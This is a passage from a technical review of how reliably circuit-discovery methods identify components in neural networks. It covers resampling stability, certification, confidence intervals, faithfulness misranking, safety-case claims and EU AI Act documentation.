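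High deletion rates can also leave a run with no prompts. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so with p_del = 0.99 a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. If an empty run returned no edges, no edge could have a frequency above 63%, and the algorithm could not certify any edge as in the circuit. It did certify edges, so it must treat empty runs differently. If it redraws them, the deletions no longer match those the proof assumes. With τ = 0.95, the same argument would then cover 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

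Large radii on small datasets are suspicious. Anani and colleagues also tried r = 59 on image classes with only 50 images each, and 59 edits are enough to replace every image with one from a different class. A valid certificate of that size would therefore mean that the component has a majority whatever the class, but researchers want a class circuit to be specific to its class.

### Smaller circuits and higher accuracy

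The practical results do not depend on the theorem. Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and looked for the circuit size with the highest accuracy on new prompts of the same kind.

| Task | p_del | τ | Stated r | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges kept after certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| IOI with harder prompts | 0.99 | 0.85 | 42 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
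| Greater-Than | 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Every circuit in the table was 100% accurate, so certification removed 58%, 38% and 75% of the edges without reducing accuracy. The IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges.

The researchers also tested the circuits on prompts with added distractions, such as an extra clause before the answer. On these prompts, certification reduced the number of edges by 40%, 2% and 80%. Accuracy on the harder IOI prompts rose from 85% to 91%, compared with 79% for the full model.

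These reductions are probably somewhat optimistic. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p_del and τ and reported the most accurate one for each task and test set, breaking ties by choosing the smaller circuit. Where accuracy is already 100%, this rule selects the smallest of many candidates, and the plain EAP-IG circuits had fewer chances to benefit from it.

Among image models, the gains were largest in ResNet-101, a convolutional network. Certification raised the accuracy of its class circuits from 83% to 95% and reduced the share of channels they used from 70% to 34%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, certification raised accuracy from 60% to 94%. The full network gets 7% of these images right.

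A circuit that scores 94% where its own network scores 7% can't be reproducing the network's behaviour. Such a score is possible because the measure tests each class circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the evidence for other classes pushes a circuit towards giving the same answer every time, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the circuit recognises the class. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

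In the image experiments, certification did better than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict cutoff adds some benefit beyond averaging, at least on this measure.

Resampling takes little extra computation for scoring methods. In ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one, because the computer can score each image once, store the scores and average different subsets of them. EAP-IG also averages scores over prompts, so the same shortcut should work for it. ACDC and learned masks have no such scores to store, so 1,000 runs would take about as long as 1,000 separate discoveries, minus any time saved by using smaller samples.

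### Edits to a dataset and new datasets

A certificate with r = 9 covers any dataset that differs from the original by at most nine edits. A new sample of 100 IOI prompts would probably share few prompts with the original, so it would fall far outside that range. Within the range, the guarantee is much stronger than a statistical one because it holds for the worst possible edits, including those that introduce prompts unrelated to the task. This suits malware detection, where an attacker chooses the changes, but circuit researchers more often want to know what circuit another ordinary sample would give.

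A borderline component can receive a valid certificate even if a fresh dataset would often fail to select it. For example, a method might average scores over prompts and keep every edge above a fixed cutoff. With p_del = 0.6, the random deletions give the average a standard deviation of about 1.22 standard errors. To reach a frequency of 0.95, an edge's average on the full dataset must be about 2.0 standard errors above the cutoff. An edge whose population mean is exactly at the cutoff will pass this test in about 2% of datasets. Its certificate is still valid in those datasets, but a fresh dataset would select the edge only half the time.

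The frequencies still contain useful information about new samples. If the runs came in pairs that used complementary halves of the prompts, Shah and Samworth's theorem would apply. Certified Circuits uses much the same computation to support a different kind of statement.

For each of 100 image classes, Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds and found a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 between the circuits. The seeds changed only the random deletions and not the images, so this overlap does not measure variation between image samples. It shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the frequencies precisely, and it would approach 1 with more runs even if the images were a poor sample. Żukowska and colleagues came closer to measuring this variation when they drew different images for each of their 20 circuits per class.

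Anani and colleagues made one such comparison by rediscovering circuits on the shifted image collections. Certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did. However, they made the comparison at the circuit size where certification had its largest accuracy advantage, and the results varied widely on ImageNet-O, a collection of images of objects outside the network's classes.

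*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how well a causal claim about a model holds up over a stated distribution of interventions. The intervals remain valid however long the researcher keeps sampling. Asiaee applied them to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The intervals describe how well a given circuit performs, but they do not measure whether the discovery method would choose that circuit again.

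### Stable and wrong

The theorem behind Certified Circuits holds for any discovery method, including one that ignores the prompts and always returns the same 300 edges. Certified Circuits would certify all 300, and it would also certify edges whose scores are too high because of a constant error in the scoring.

Researchers can measure this problem in malware detection. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, meaning that the detector's answer was both correct and provably stable under such changes for 91% of files. Calculating certified accuracy requires knowing which files are malicious, and researchers rarely have comparable correct answers for circuits found in real language models.

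Anani and colleagues argue that abstention removes components that reflect quirks of the dataset. Their images support this for some classes. In the circuit for "digital watch", the channels that certification dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists, while those it kept responded to watch faces and dials. But like stability selection, the algorithm also drops interchangeable components that split the vote, even when the task needs one of them.

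## How should a report state its confidence in each component?

Readers of a circuit paper need to know which components would reappear if someone repeated the analysis. That depends on what changes, which could be the prompts, the templates, the search order or the random seed. A component may survive nearly every change of prompts but only half the changes of search order, so a report needs a separate figure for each kind of change. The procedure below combines the statistical methods already described with recent proposals from interpretability researchers. None of the circuit studies discussed so far followed all of it.

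### Stating what the claim covers

A report should first state which prompts the claim is about and what the experiment does to the network. Asiaee recommends stating both as probability distributions, one for prompts and one for interventions, and shows that the choice of interventions can greatly change the result. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Asiaee compared a network with simplified versions of it while swapping some of their internal values for values from another image. One simplified version agreed with the original network 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

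For a circuit, the statement might be "IOI sentences from these 15 templates, with names drawn evenly from this list; each removed edge takes its value from a sentence with three different names". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes also reporting the thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format that lets an auditor recompute the same statistics.

It also recommends repeating the analysis on a network with randomised weights as a baseline for inclusion frequencies. If an edge is selected in 90% of runs on the randomised network, its high frequency in the trained network may come from the architecture or the scoring method rather than from anything the network learned.

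### Rerunning the whole analysis

Each rerun should repeat every choice that the data influenced, including the threshold. For example, if a researcher kept 300 edges because that was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, each rerun has to keep however many edges are needed to reach 0.85. The number can stay fixed at 300 if the researcher chose it before seeing any scores.

A fixed threshold would hide differences in stability like those found in a medical study. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* re-examined a ten-gene blood test for sepsis by repeating the entire selection on 200 bootstrap samples. The original analysis had set the lasso-like tuning parameter to 0.1, but 130 of the 200 reruns selected 0.03. Each rerun selected between 3 and 19 genes, and together they selected 109 different genes. Of the ten original genes, the most stable reappeared in 76.5% of reruns and the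 least stable in 8%. The gene with the largest coefficient reappeared in only 41.5%, so a large coefficient in one analysis does not guarantee stability.

### Prompts or templates?

Ordinary resampling treats every prompt as an independent draw, but prompts from the same template tend to give similar scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text, where both the usual standard error and a simple bootstrap are invalid. If each template supplies m prompts, and the effects of an edge on two prompts from one template have correlation ρ, the variance of the average effect is

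(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the total number of prompts. With 15 templates, 100 prompts from each and ρ = 0.2, the bracket equals 20.8. The 1,500 prompts are then only as informative as 72 independent ones. Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 15/0.2 = 75.

The remedy is to resample whole templates, so that all the prompts from a template enter or leave a sample together. Whether this is appropriate depends on the claim. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to adjust standard errors, and that the decision should depend on how the researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment. If a claim covers only the 15 templates in the dataset, the researcher should resample prompts within each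 template and keep the templates' shares fixed. If it covers the IOI task in general, the templates are a sample too, and the researcher should resample them. Even then, the estimated uncertainty is probably too small, because 15 sentences written by one person are not a random selection of English wordings.

Resampling also needs enough groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits form two clusters, according to which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, the grouping followed finer differences in wording. A bootstrap from two groups picks the same group twice half the time and provides little information about a third group. Reporting a circuit for each group is better. With somewhat more groups, the intervals are still unreliable, and *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for small benchmarks, warns that the standard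 correction for grouped questions also fails on small datasets.

### Separating the data from the search

To measure the effect of search order in ACDC, a researcher should shuffle the order of heads within each layer and keep the prompts fixed. To measure the effect of the data, they should change the prompts and keep the order fixed.

With learned masks, Shah and Samworth's bounds require a new seed for each half of the data, so differences between the halves can come from either the prompts or the seed. A second set of runs, with different seeds on the same prompts, shows how much the seed contributes. Each ablation or metric should have its own table.

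### A worked example

The following table gives invented results for six edges in an ACDC analysis of IOI with 15 templates. Each frequency comes from 100 reruns. For the "Prompts" column, the reruns use random halves of the prompts within every template. For "Templates", they use 50 random splits of the templates into two groups, and for "Order", they use all the prompts in different search orders. The effect is the drop in the logit difference when the researcher patches that edge alone on fresh prompts.

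| Edge | Prompts | Templates | Order | Effect in logits (95% interval) | Substitute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.35) | None found | Include |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | None found | Include; small effect |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.30) | None found | Include for one template |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | Edge 5 | Include as "4 or 5" |
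| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | Edge 4 | Include as "4 or 5" |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | None found | Undecided |

The table needs to report both stability and effect size, because edges 1 and 2 are equally stable but one has eight times the effect of the other.

Edge 3 has an effect of 1.5 logits on one template and none on the other 14. Whenever the researcher splits the templates in two, exactly one group contains that template, so the edge's selection frequency is 0.50. Resampling only the prompts would have made the edge look secure.

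Edges 4 and 5 can replace each other. The prompt and template reruns all use the same search order, in which ACDC visits edge 5 first and deletes it, so those two columns would lead a reader to trust edge 4 and dismiss edge 5. Only the reruns with other orders show that the choice was arbitrary. The effect column would not help either, because patching either edge alone does almost nothing. To see their effect, the researcher has to patch both together, which lowers the logit difference by 0.80 in this example. Counted as a group, the two edges have a frequency of 1.00.

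A single pooled frequency would lose most of this information. Averaging the three columns gives 0.82 for edge 3, which matters for only one template, and 0.83 for edge 4, which has a perfect substitute. The pooled frequency also depends on how many reruns of each kind the researcher did. With 1,000 prompt reruns instead of 100, it would be 0.95 for edge 4.

The researcher needs to set a rule for the verdicts in advance. One option is to apply the earlier cutoffs of 0.9 for inclusion and 0.1 for exclusion to every column, and investigate the rest. Leaving edge 6 undecided follows Anani and colleagues, whose algorithm abstains on such components.

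### How precise is an inclusion frequency?

If 90 of 100 reruns select an edge, its estimated frequency is 0.90, but another 100 reruns might give 0.87 or 0.93. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

[f + z²/2n ± z √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where f is the observed frequency, n the number of reruns, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100 this gives 0.83 to 0.94. With 900 out of 1,000 it narrows to between 0.88 and 0.92. The simpler textbook formula, f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n), breaks down near the ends of the scale. When all 100 reruns select an edge, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.96 to 1. (Reruns on complementary halves are not fully independent, so for them the formula is only approximate.)

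Like the interval for the chance-corrected stability measure, this one covers only the error from doing a finite number of reruns, not the error from using a limited set of prompts. That second error can be calculated for a method that averages scores and keeps every edge above a fixed cutoff. If half-size subsamples select an edge 90% of the time, its average score is 1.28 standard errors above the cutoff. The population mean could plausibly lie up to 1.96 standard errors to either side of that average, or from 0.68 standard errors below the cutoff to 3.24 above it. An analysis of a new dataset of the same size would therefore have between a 25% and a 99.9% chance of selecting the edge.

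More reruns can't narrow that range. Only more prompts or templates can move the edge's average more standard errors away from the cutoff. A report that gives "0.90 (0.83 to 0.94)" should therefore state that the interval applies to reruns on these prompts. It should also give the number of prompts in each rerun, since the frequency depends on it.

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good minimum?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit paper report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8 and recommend a warning in papers whose circuits fall below it, though they say principled thresholds need wider discussion.

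One hundred resamples is a sensible number. It estimates any component's frequency to within about 0.10. The threshold of 0.8 is harder to defend, mainly because its meaning changes with the size of the circuit. If two circuits each have k edges and differ in d of them, their index is

(k − d) / (k + d)

which exceeds 0.8 only if d is less than k/9. Two circuits of nine edges or fewer can't exceed 0.8 unless they are identical. Two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ in 111. At the far end of the scale, random circuits pass once they contain about 89% of the graph, although a chance-corrected index would prevent that.

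In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, only the single-edge agreement circuit for GPT-2 small met the standard, and even that circuit depended on the scoring method. When they changed only the variant of EAP-IG, they got a circuit with 21 edges that didn't include the original edge. The two circuits had almost the same error (6% and 5%). Bootstrapping the prompts couldn't have revealed this dependence, because it leaves the scoring method unchanged.

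A high average can also hide the fact that resamples produce two different circuits. Suppose that 90% of resamples return one circuit and 10% return another with no edges in common. The mean index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes, even though one analysis in ten would have reported an entirely different circuit. Méloux and colleagues found indices that clustered around more than one value in GPT-2 small, though they note that a few borderline edges could also cause this. They also list as a limitation that the index weights all edges equally.

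The 0.8 guideline is therefore most useful as a warning sign. A low value in a circuit of 500 edges is a good reason for caution, but a report with a high value still needs the table of individual components.

### Why selected circuits need fresh prompts

Selection favours components whose scores happened to come out too high. If 10,000 edges each have an average effect of zero and their errors are independent, the highest score will typically be almost four standard errors above zero, so that edge will look convincing on the prompts used to score it.

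Edges near the cutoff show a milder version of the same bias. Edge 6 in the worked example has a true effect of 0.06 logits. If the cutoff is also 0.06 and the standard error is 0.015, about half of all datasets will select the edge, and in those datasets its score will average 0.072, which is 20% too high. Wallisch and colleagues call this overestimate the relative conditional bias and suggest measuring it by resampling. Circuit researchers can instead measure the effect again on new prompts.

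*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) is a good example to follow. It uses separate sets of IOI prompts for discovery (13,000), validation (10,000) and testing (100,000), and another separate set to supply ablation values. GPT-2 small gives the wrong answer on only 884 of the 100,000 test prompts. A random test set of 100 prompts would contain about one such error, so it would give little evidence of whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. The study therefore scores its circuits on all 884 errors and 10,000 of the other prompts, then weights the results to match the original proportions.

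If the claim extends to new wordings, some templates should be held out of discovery entirely, because new prompts from the templates used in discovery would not expose an edge like edge 3.

A good result on fresh data supports the circuit as a whole much more than it supports each component. In the sepsis study, 199 of the 200 gene lists separated patients from controls perfectly in an independent dataset, although the lists had little in common. Because so many different lists worked, perfect accuracy gave almost no evidence about whether any one gene belonged in a list.

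### Testing a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for a circuit that someone has already selected. Three of them check whether the circuit is ideal:

- equivalence: the circuit performs the task as well as the full model
- independence: without the circuit, the rest of the model retains nothing related to the task
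- minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges

The minimality test is the most relevant to individual components. It adds a random path to the circuit and then removes one edge of that path. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the output typically changes when an unneeded edge is removed. If removing one of the circuit's own edges changes the output no more than that, the edge is probably unnecessary. This provides a practical threshold for "no effect" in a network where almost every edge has some effect. But the test removes edges one at a time, so if a circuit contained both edge 4 and edge 5, each would look unnecessary.

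Two further tests compare the candidate circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the researchers draw 100 random circuits to check whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from networks that other researchers had built to run specific programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed all three ideal tests. A circuit for repeating sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed without reducing faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing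 90% of the model's edges.

The researchers acknowledge that a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to show a problem, and that they did not measure how often the tests miss one. A small sample could therefore make a circuit look better than it is. Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests also take the circuit as given. They can show that a circuit works but not that the same method would find it again.

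Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity also evaluates a given circuit, but it accounts for researchers checking their results repeatedly. They often look after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when the results seem clear, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of error at each look, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of looks. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously, so researchers can stop at any time.

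The simplest version spreads the permitted error δ over all sample sizes. After n prompts, the interval extends

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

on either side of the average. For δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is 0.070. A more efficient version imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value of the mean. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. Any value against which the gambler does that well is therefore excluded from the interval.

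Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on IOI by restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that returns, limited to between 0 and 1. Every set averaged between 0.96 and 0.97. At 2,000 prompts, the betting method's intervals extended about 0.005 on either side. The method needed 102 prompts to show that the 13 heads restore at least 90% of the lost difference, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

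These results also show that readers can conclude little from a precise interval alone. Three heads restored 96% of the difference and 13 heads restored 97%, so the score gives almost no evidence about the other ten. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that the quantity captures the mechanism.

Testing many components at once requires wider intervals. Asiaee's simplest recommendation is to divide the permitted error by the number of components. For all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this makes ordinary intervals about 2.5 times as wide. A researcher who selects 300 edges and then tests only those on fresh prompts needs intervals 1.9 times the ordinary width. Asiaee asks researchers who skip this correction to state that their intervals are optimistic.

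### Can faithfulness choose between circuits?

A hundred reruns produce many different circuits, and one option is to publish the most faithful. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good way to choose in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They ran four discovery methods with 30 seeds each on four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared pairs of same-sized circuits from the same method. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model (for Greater-Than, how often its answer was correct). They call a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure.

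| Discovery method | Misranked, corrupted-prompt values | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The columns differ in the ablation the researchers used for the faithfulness score. To measure the circuits' answers, the researchers always replaced the removed edges with activations from other prompts.

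The losses are small when the faithfulness score also uses those activations. A single prompt can shift the second measure by a percentage point, so part of the misranking is probably sampling noise. The two measures also differ by design, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a few near-ties wrong. Zero ablation is more worrying because the losses are larger and the faithfulness score ranks the worse circuit higher in about 40% of pairs.

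Geng and colleagues think misranking occurs because ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, which affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked in the same way on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 restorations per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness on both sets. With so many attempts, some could succeed by chance, but the check on separate prompts makes this less likely. The result is good evidence that ablation contributes to persistent misranking, though it doesn't show how much of the misranking in the table is persistent.

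Their standard of comparison also has limits. It uses ablation itself, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. A difference of one or two points in faithfulness is therefore a weak reason for a report to prefer one rerun's circuit to another's. The inclusion frequencies are calculated from all the reruns, so reporting them avoids that choice.

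### What the procedure costs

As Anani and colleagues did with images, a researcher who uses EAP or EAP-IG can score each prompt once and store the results. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is 32,491 × 1,000, or about 32 million numbers, which take up roughly 130 megabytes. Every rerun is then a weighted average

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(e)

where Sᵢ(e) is the score of edge e on prompt i. For a bootstrap, wᵢ is the number of times the sample contains prompt i. For a random half it is 2 or 0, and for template resampling all prompts from one template have the same weight. Hundreds of reruns take seconds or minutes. If each rerun chooses its threshold by faithfulness, the researcher also has to run the candidate circuits, and this soon becomes the main expense. Ten candidates in each of 100 reruns, tested on 1,000 prompts, require a million runs of the model.

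ACDC and learned masks produce no reusable scores, so every rerun must repeat the full discovery. For ACDC, that means up to 32,491 tests, each running the model on all the prompts. Geng and colleagues limited each discovery run to 30 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. At that limit, the 300 reruns in the worked example would take up to 150 hours on one chip. This is practical for GPT-2 small but perhaps not for a model a thousand times larger. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit with six discovery algorithms, reports the running time of each on IOI, which helps in estimating how long reruns will take.

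A researcher who can do only 20 reruns should still do them and report the wider interval. If 18 of the 20 select an edge, the interval is 0.70 to 0.97, which is narrow enough to distinguish a stable edge from one selected half the time.

Exact patching takes the most compute of the options. Scoring every edge this way on 1,000 prompts takes 65 million runs of GPT-2 small, by Méloux and colleagues' formula. But most edges are so far from the cutoff that the approximation error hardly matters. If the stored scores leave 500 edges in doubt, patching only those edges exactly takes one million runs.

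## What can a circuit support in a safety argument or a regulatory filing?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an existing method for building such arguments to the most advanced AI models. It discusses which defeaters (specific doubts about the argument) to resolve first, and how much confidence is possible when some risks remain. A circuit's instability is a defeater for any argument that relies on the circuit, but how serious it is depends on the claim the argument is meant to support.

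### Four claims about a circuit

Suppose a developer finds a circuit for writing malicious code and cites it in a safety case. The argument could rest on any of four claims:

| Claim | Direct test | What stable selection adds |
|---|---|---|
| This component contributes | Patch it on fresh prompts | Evidence that it matters across prompts of this kind |
| This set suffices | Ablate everything else | Evidence that another analyst would find a similar set |
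| Removing it stops the behaviour | Ablate the set in the full model | Very little |
| No other route exists | Rule out every alternative set | Nothing |

Stable selection is most useful as evidence that a component contributes to the behaviour. Even for that claim it can't replace patching, because a scoring error that repeats across runs also produces high inclusion frequencies. One working circuit is enough to show sufficiency, even if other runs would have found a different one. To show that removing a set of edges stops the behaviour, the developer has to remove the whole set together, because deleting one edge at a time can miss the effect, as it did for the three-edge core in IOI.

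Stable selection can't show that no other route exists, because a discovery method may prefer the same route every time. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes this easy to see. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2, v3 | x1 |
| v4, v5 | 1 if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 |
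| v6 | 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of components equal 1. The values of v2 and v3 cancel, as do those of v4 and v5, so the output always equals x2.

The first three claims are true of v1 for every possible input. It contributes, it gives the right output by itself, and without it the output is always 0. It is also the only component that works alone, so a search for the smallest circuit would find it every time. But v2 and v4 together also compute x2. They have no visible effect in the full network because v3 and v5 cancel them. If further training silenced v3 and v5, the network could do the task without v1.

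Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Their main contribution is to strengthen the sufficiency claim. Instead of testing a circuit on sample inputs, they use verification software to prove that

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a set distance of a test image. Circuits that they had checked only on samples could fail after an arbitrarily small change to the input. The experiments used small vision models, however, and even a proof of sufficiency does not rule out a second circuit.

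The difference between removing a behaviour and closing every route to it also matters in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions testing that knowledge, but most of the training methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

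### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Mahale tested a more modest use of circuits, which is to describe where in a model a behaviour occurs. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same tool should be able to file compatible statements.

Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis plan and decision rules before the main runs. The study used GPT-2 small and IOI, and every option for every setting came from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program converted the circuits from the other 7,561 into statements that each named the dominant part of the model (early, middle or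 late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two different specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum runs over the statements. If six of ten analysts report "early", three "late" and one "middle", the sum is 30 + 6 + 0 = 36. Dividing by 90 gives 0.4, so the flip rate is 60%.

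Mahale's filing criterion uses only the most common statement. With a tolerance α, that statement is fit to file if at least a fraction 1 − α of the specifications yield it. In the example the share is 60%, which is too low even for the study's loosest tolerance, 0.20. If nine of the ten analysts had agreed, the statement would pass at tolerances of 0.10 and 0.20 but not at 0.05.

The actual circuits gave nine different statements. The most common, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and the next, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5%. The flip rate was 73.2%, and it stayed high when Mahale compared only specifications that shared a setting:

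| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same seed | 73.1% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, size class left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, size class left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Mahale concludes that standardising any one setting would not make these statements fit to file.

### How much of the disagreement would matter in practice?

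The contradiction between "early" and "late" partly reflects the difference between huge circuits and tiny ones. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because the only other statement common enough to cover them all describes sparse circuits. The 10,000-edge circuits account for two thirds of the specifications behind the leading statement. Each contains 31% of the model's edges, so locating it in one part of the model is not very informative.

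Comparing circuits of the same size is fairer, but the 27.1% is an average over very different groups. Mahale gives a breakdown for statements that include the size class, for which the average is almost the same (27.5%), and compares them with random circuits of the same sizes:

| Edges | Circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20–200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
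| 500–2,000 | 928 | 43–57% | 0–14% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

The ten-edge circuits produce about 87% of the flips between circuits of equal size, because the formula counts pairs of circuits and this group is the largest. These circuits did little better than guessing, so a careful analyst wouldn't include them in a filing. But flip rates were also high for circuits with 20 to 2,000 edges, so the problem isn't confined to circuits that fail at the task.

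With size held fixed, the discovered circuits had an overall flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for the random ones. Mahale takes this as evidence that the discovered circuits carry information about the model. The advantage comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 edges. Above that, the random circuits are more consistent, but only because a thousand random edges touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so the program always returns the same statement.

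The 73.2% would be the probability that two real analysts disagree if analysts picked their settings at random from the surviving specifications, but many probably use a tool's defaults. For this reason, Mahale reports no p-values, and the 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8% describes only uncertainty within the grid.

The surviving specifications are also unbalanced across the four metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance suffers when the circuit is removed, lost only 0.3% of its specifications, while the other three lost between 63% and 78%. It therefore makes up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, and about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. The 59.4% in the table is mostly the flip rate for comprehensiveness, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a regulator prescribed KL divergence.

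In this study the seed determines which prompts the analyst samples. Fixing it lowered the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points, but this doesn't show that the prompts have no effect, because two specifications with the same seed usually differ in several other settings, which are enough to change the statement. Measuring the effect of the prompts would require comparing specifications that differ only in the seed.

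Mahale also chose the program that turns circuits into statements. Moving the size boundaries changed the flip rate only to between 70% and 77%. The decision to name a single dominant part of the model matters more. If a circuit is split almost evenly between early and late layers, a small change in the circuit can reverse the statement.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

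Under the filing criterion, a low share is a good reason not to file a statement, but a high share doesn't show that the statement is true. An analyst can pass by declaring a narrower range of settings, although Mahale requires a citation for each option. A vaguer statement also passes more easily, and a method that always makes the same mistake passes with a share of 100%.

### Does the EU AI Act require circuits?

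Annex IV lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The version in force since July 2026, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not mention circuits. The most relevant points are:

- 2(b): the system's general logic, its design choices, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
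- 2(e): human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs
- 2(g): testing procedures, metrics and signed test reports
- 3: capabilities, limitations, expected accuracy and foreseeable unintended outcomes

The phrase about parameters comes closest to requiring a description of a network's internals. But it appears in a list of design specifications, and a provider could plausibly satisfy it with an ordinary account of the architecture and training. Point 2(e) concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. A bank using a credit-scoring system needs to know how to interpret a score, and a list of attention heads would not help.

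Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer, not the company that built the system, must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An explanation such as "early layers" would be useless to a rejected loan applicant. Mahale also tested statements for affected people, which name the part of the input that mattered most. These are closer to what Article 86 requires, but they still flipped in 40% to 67% of pairs.

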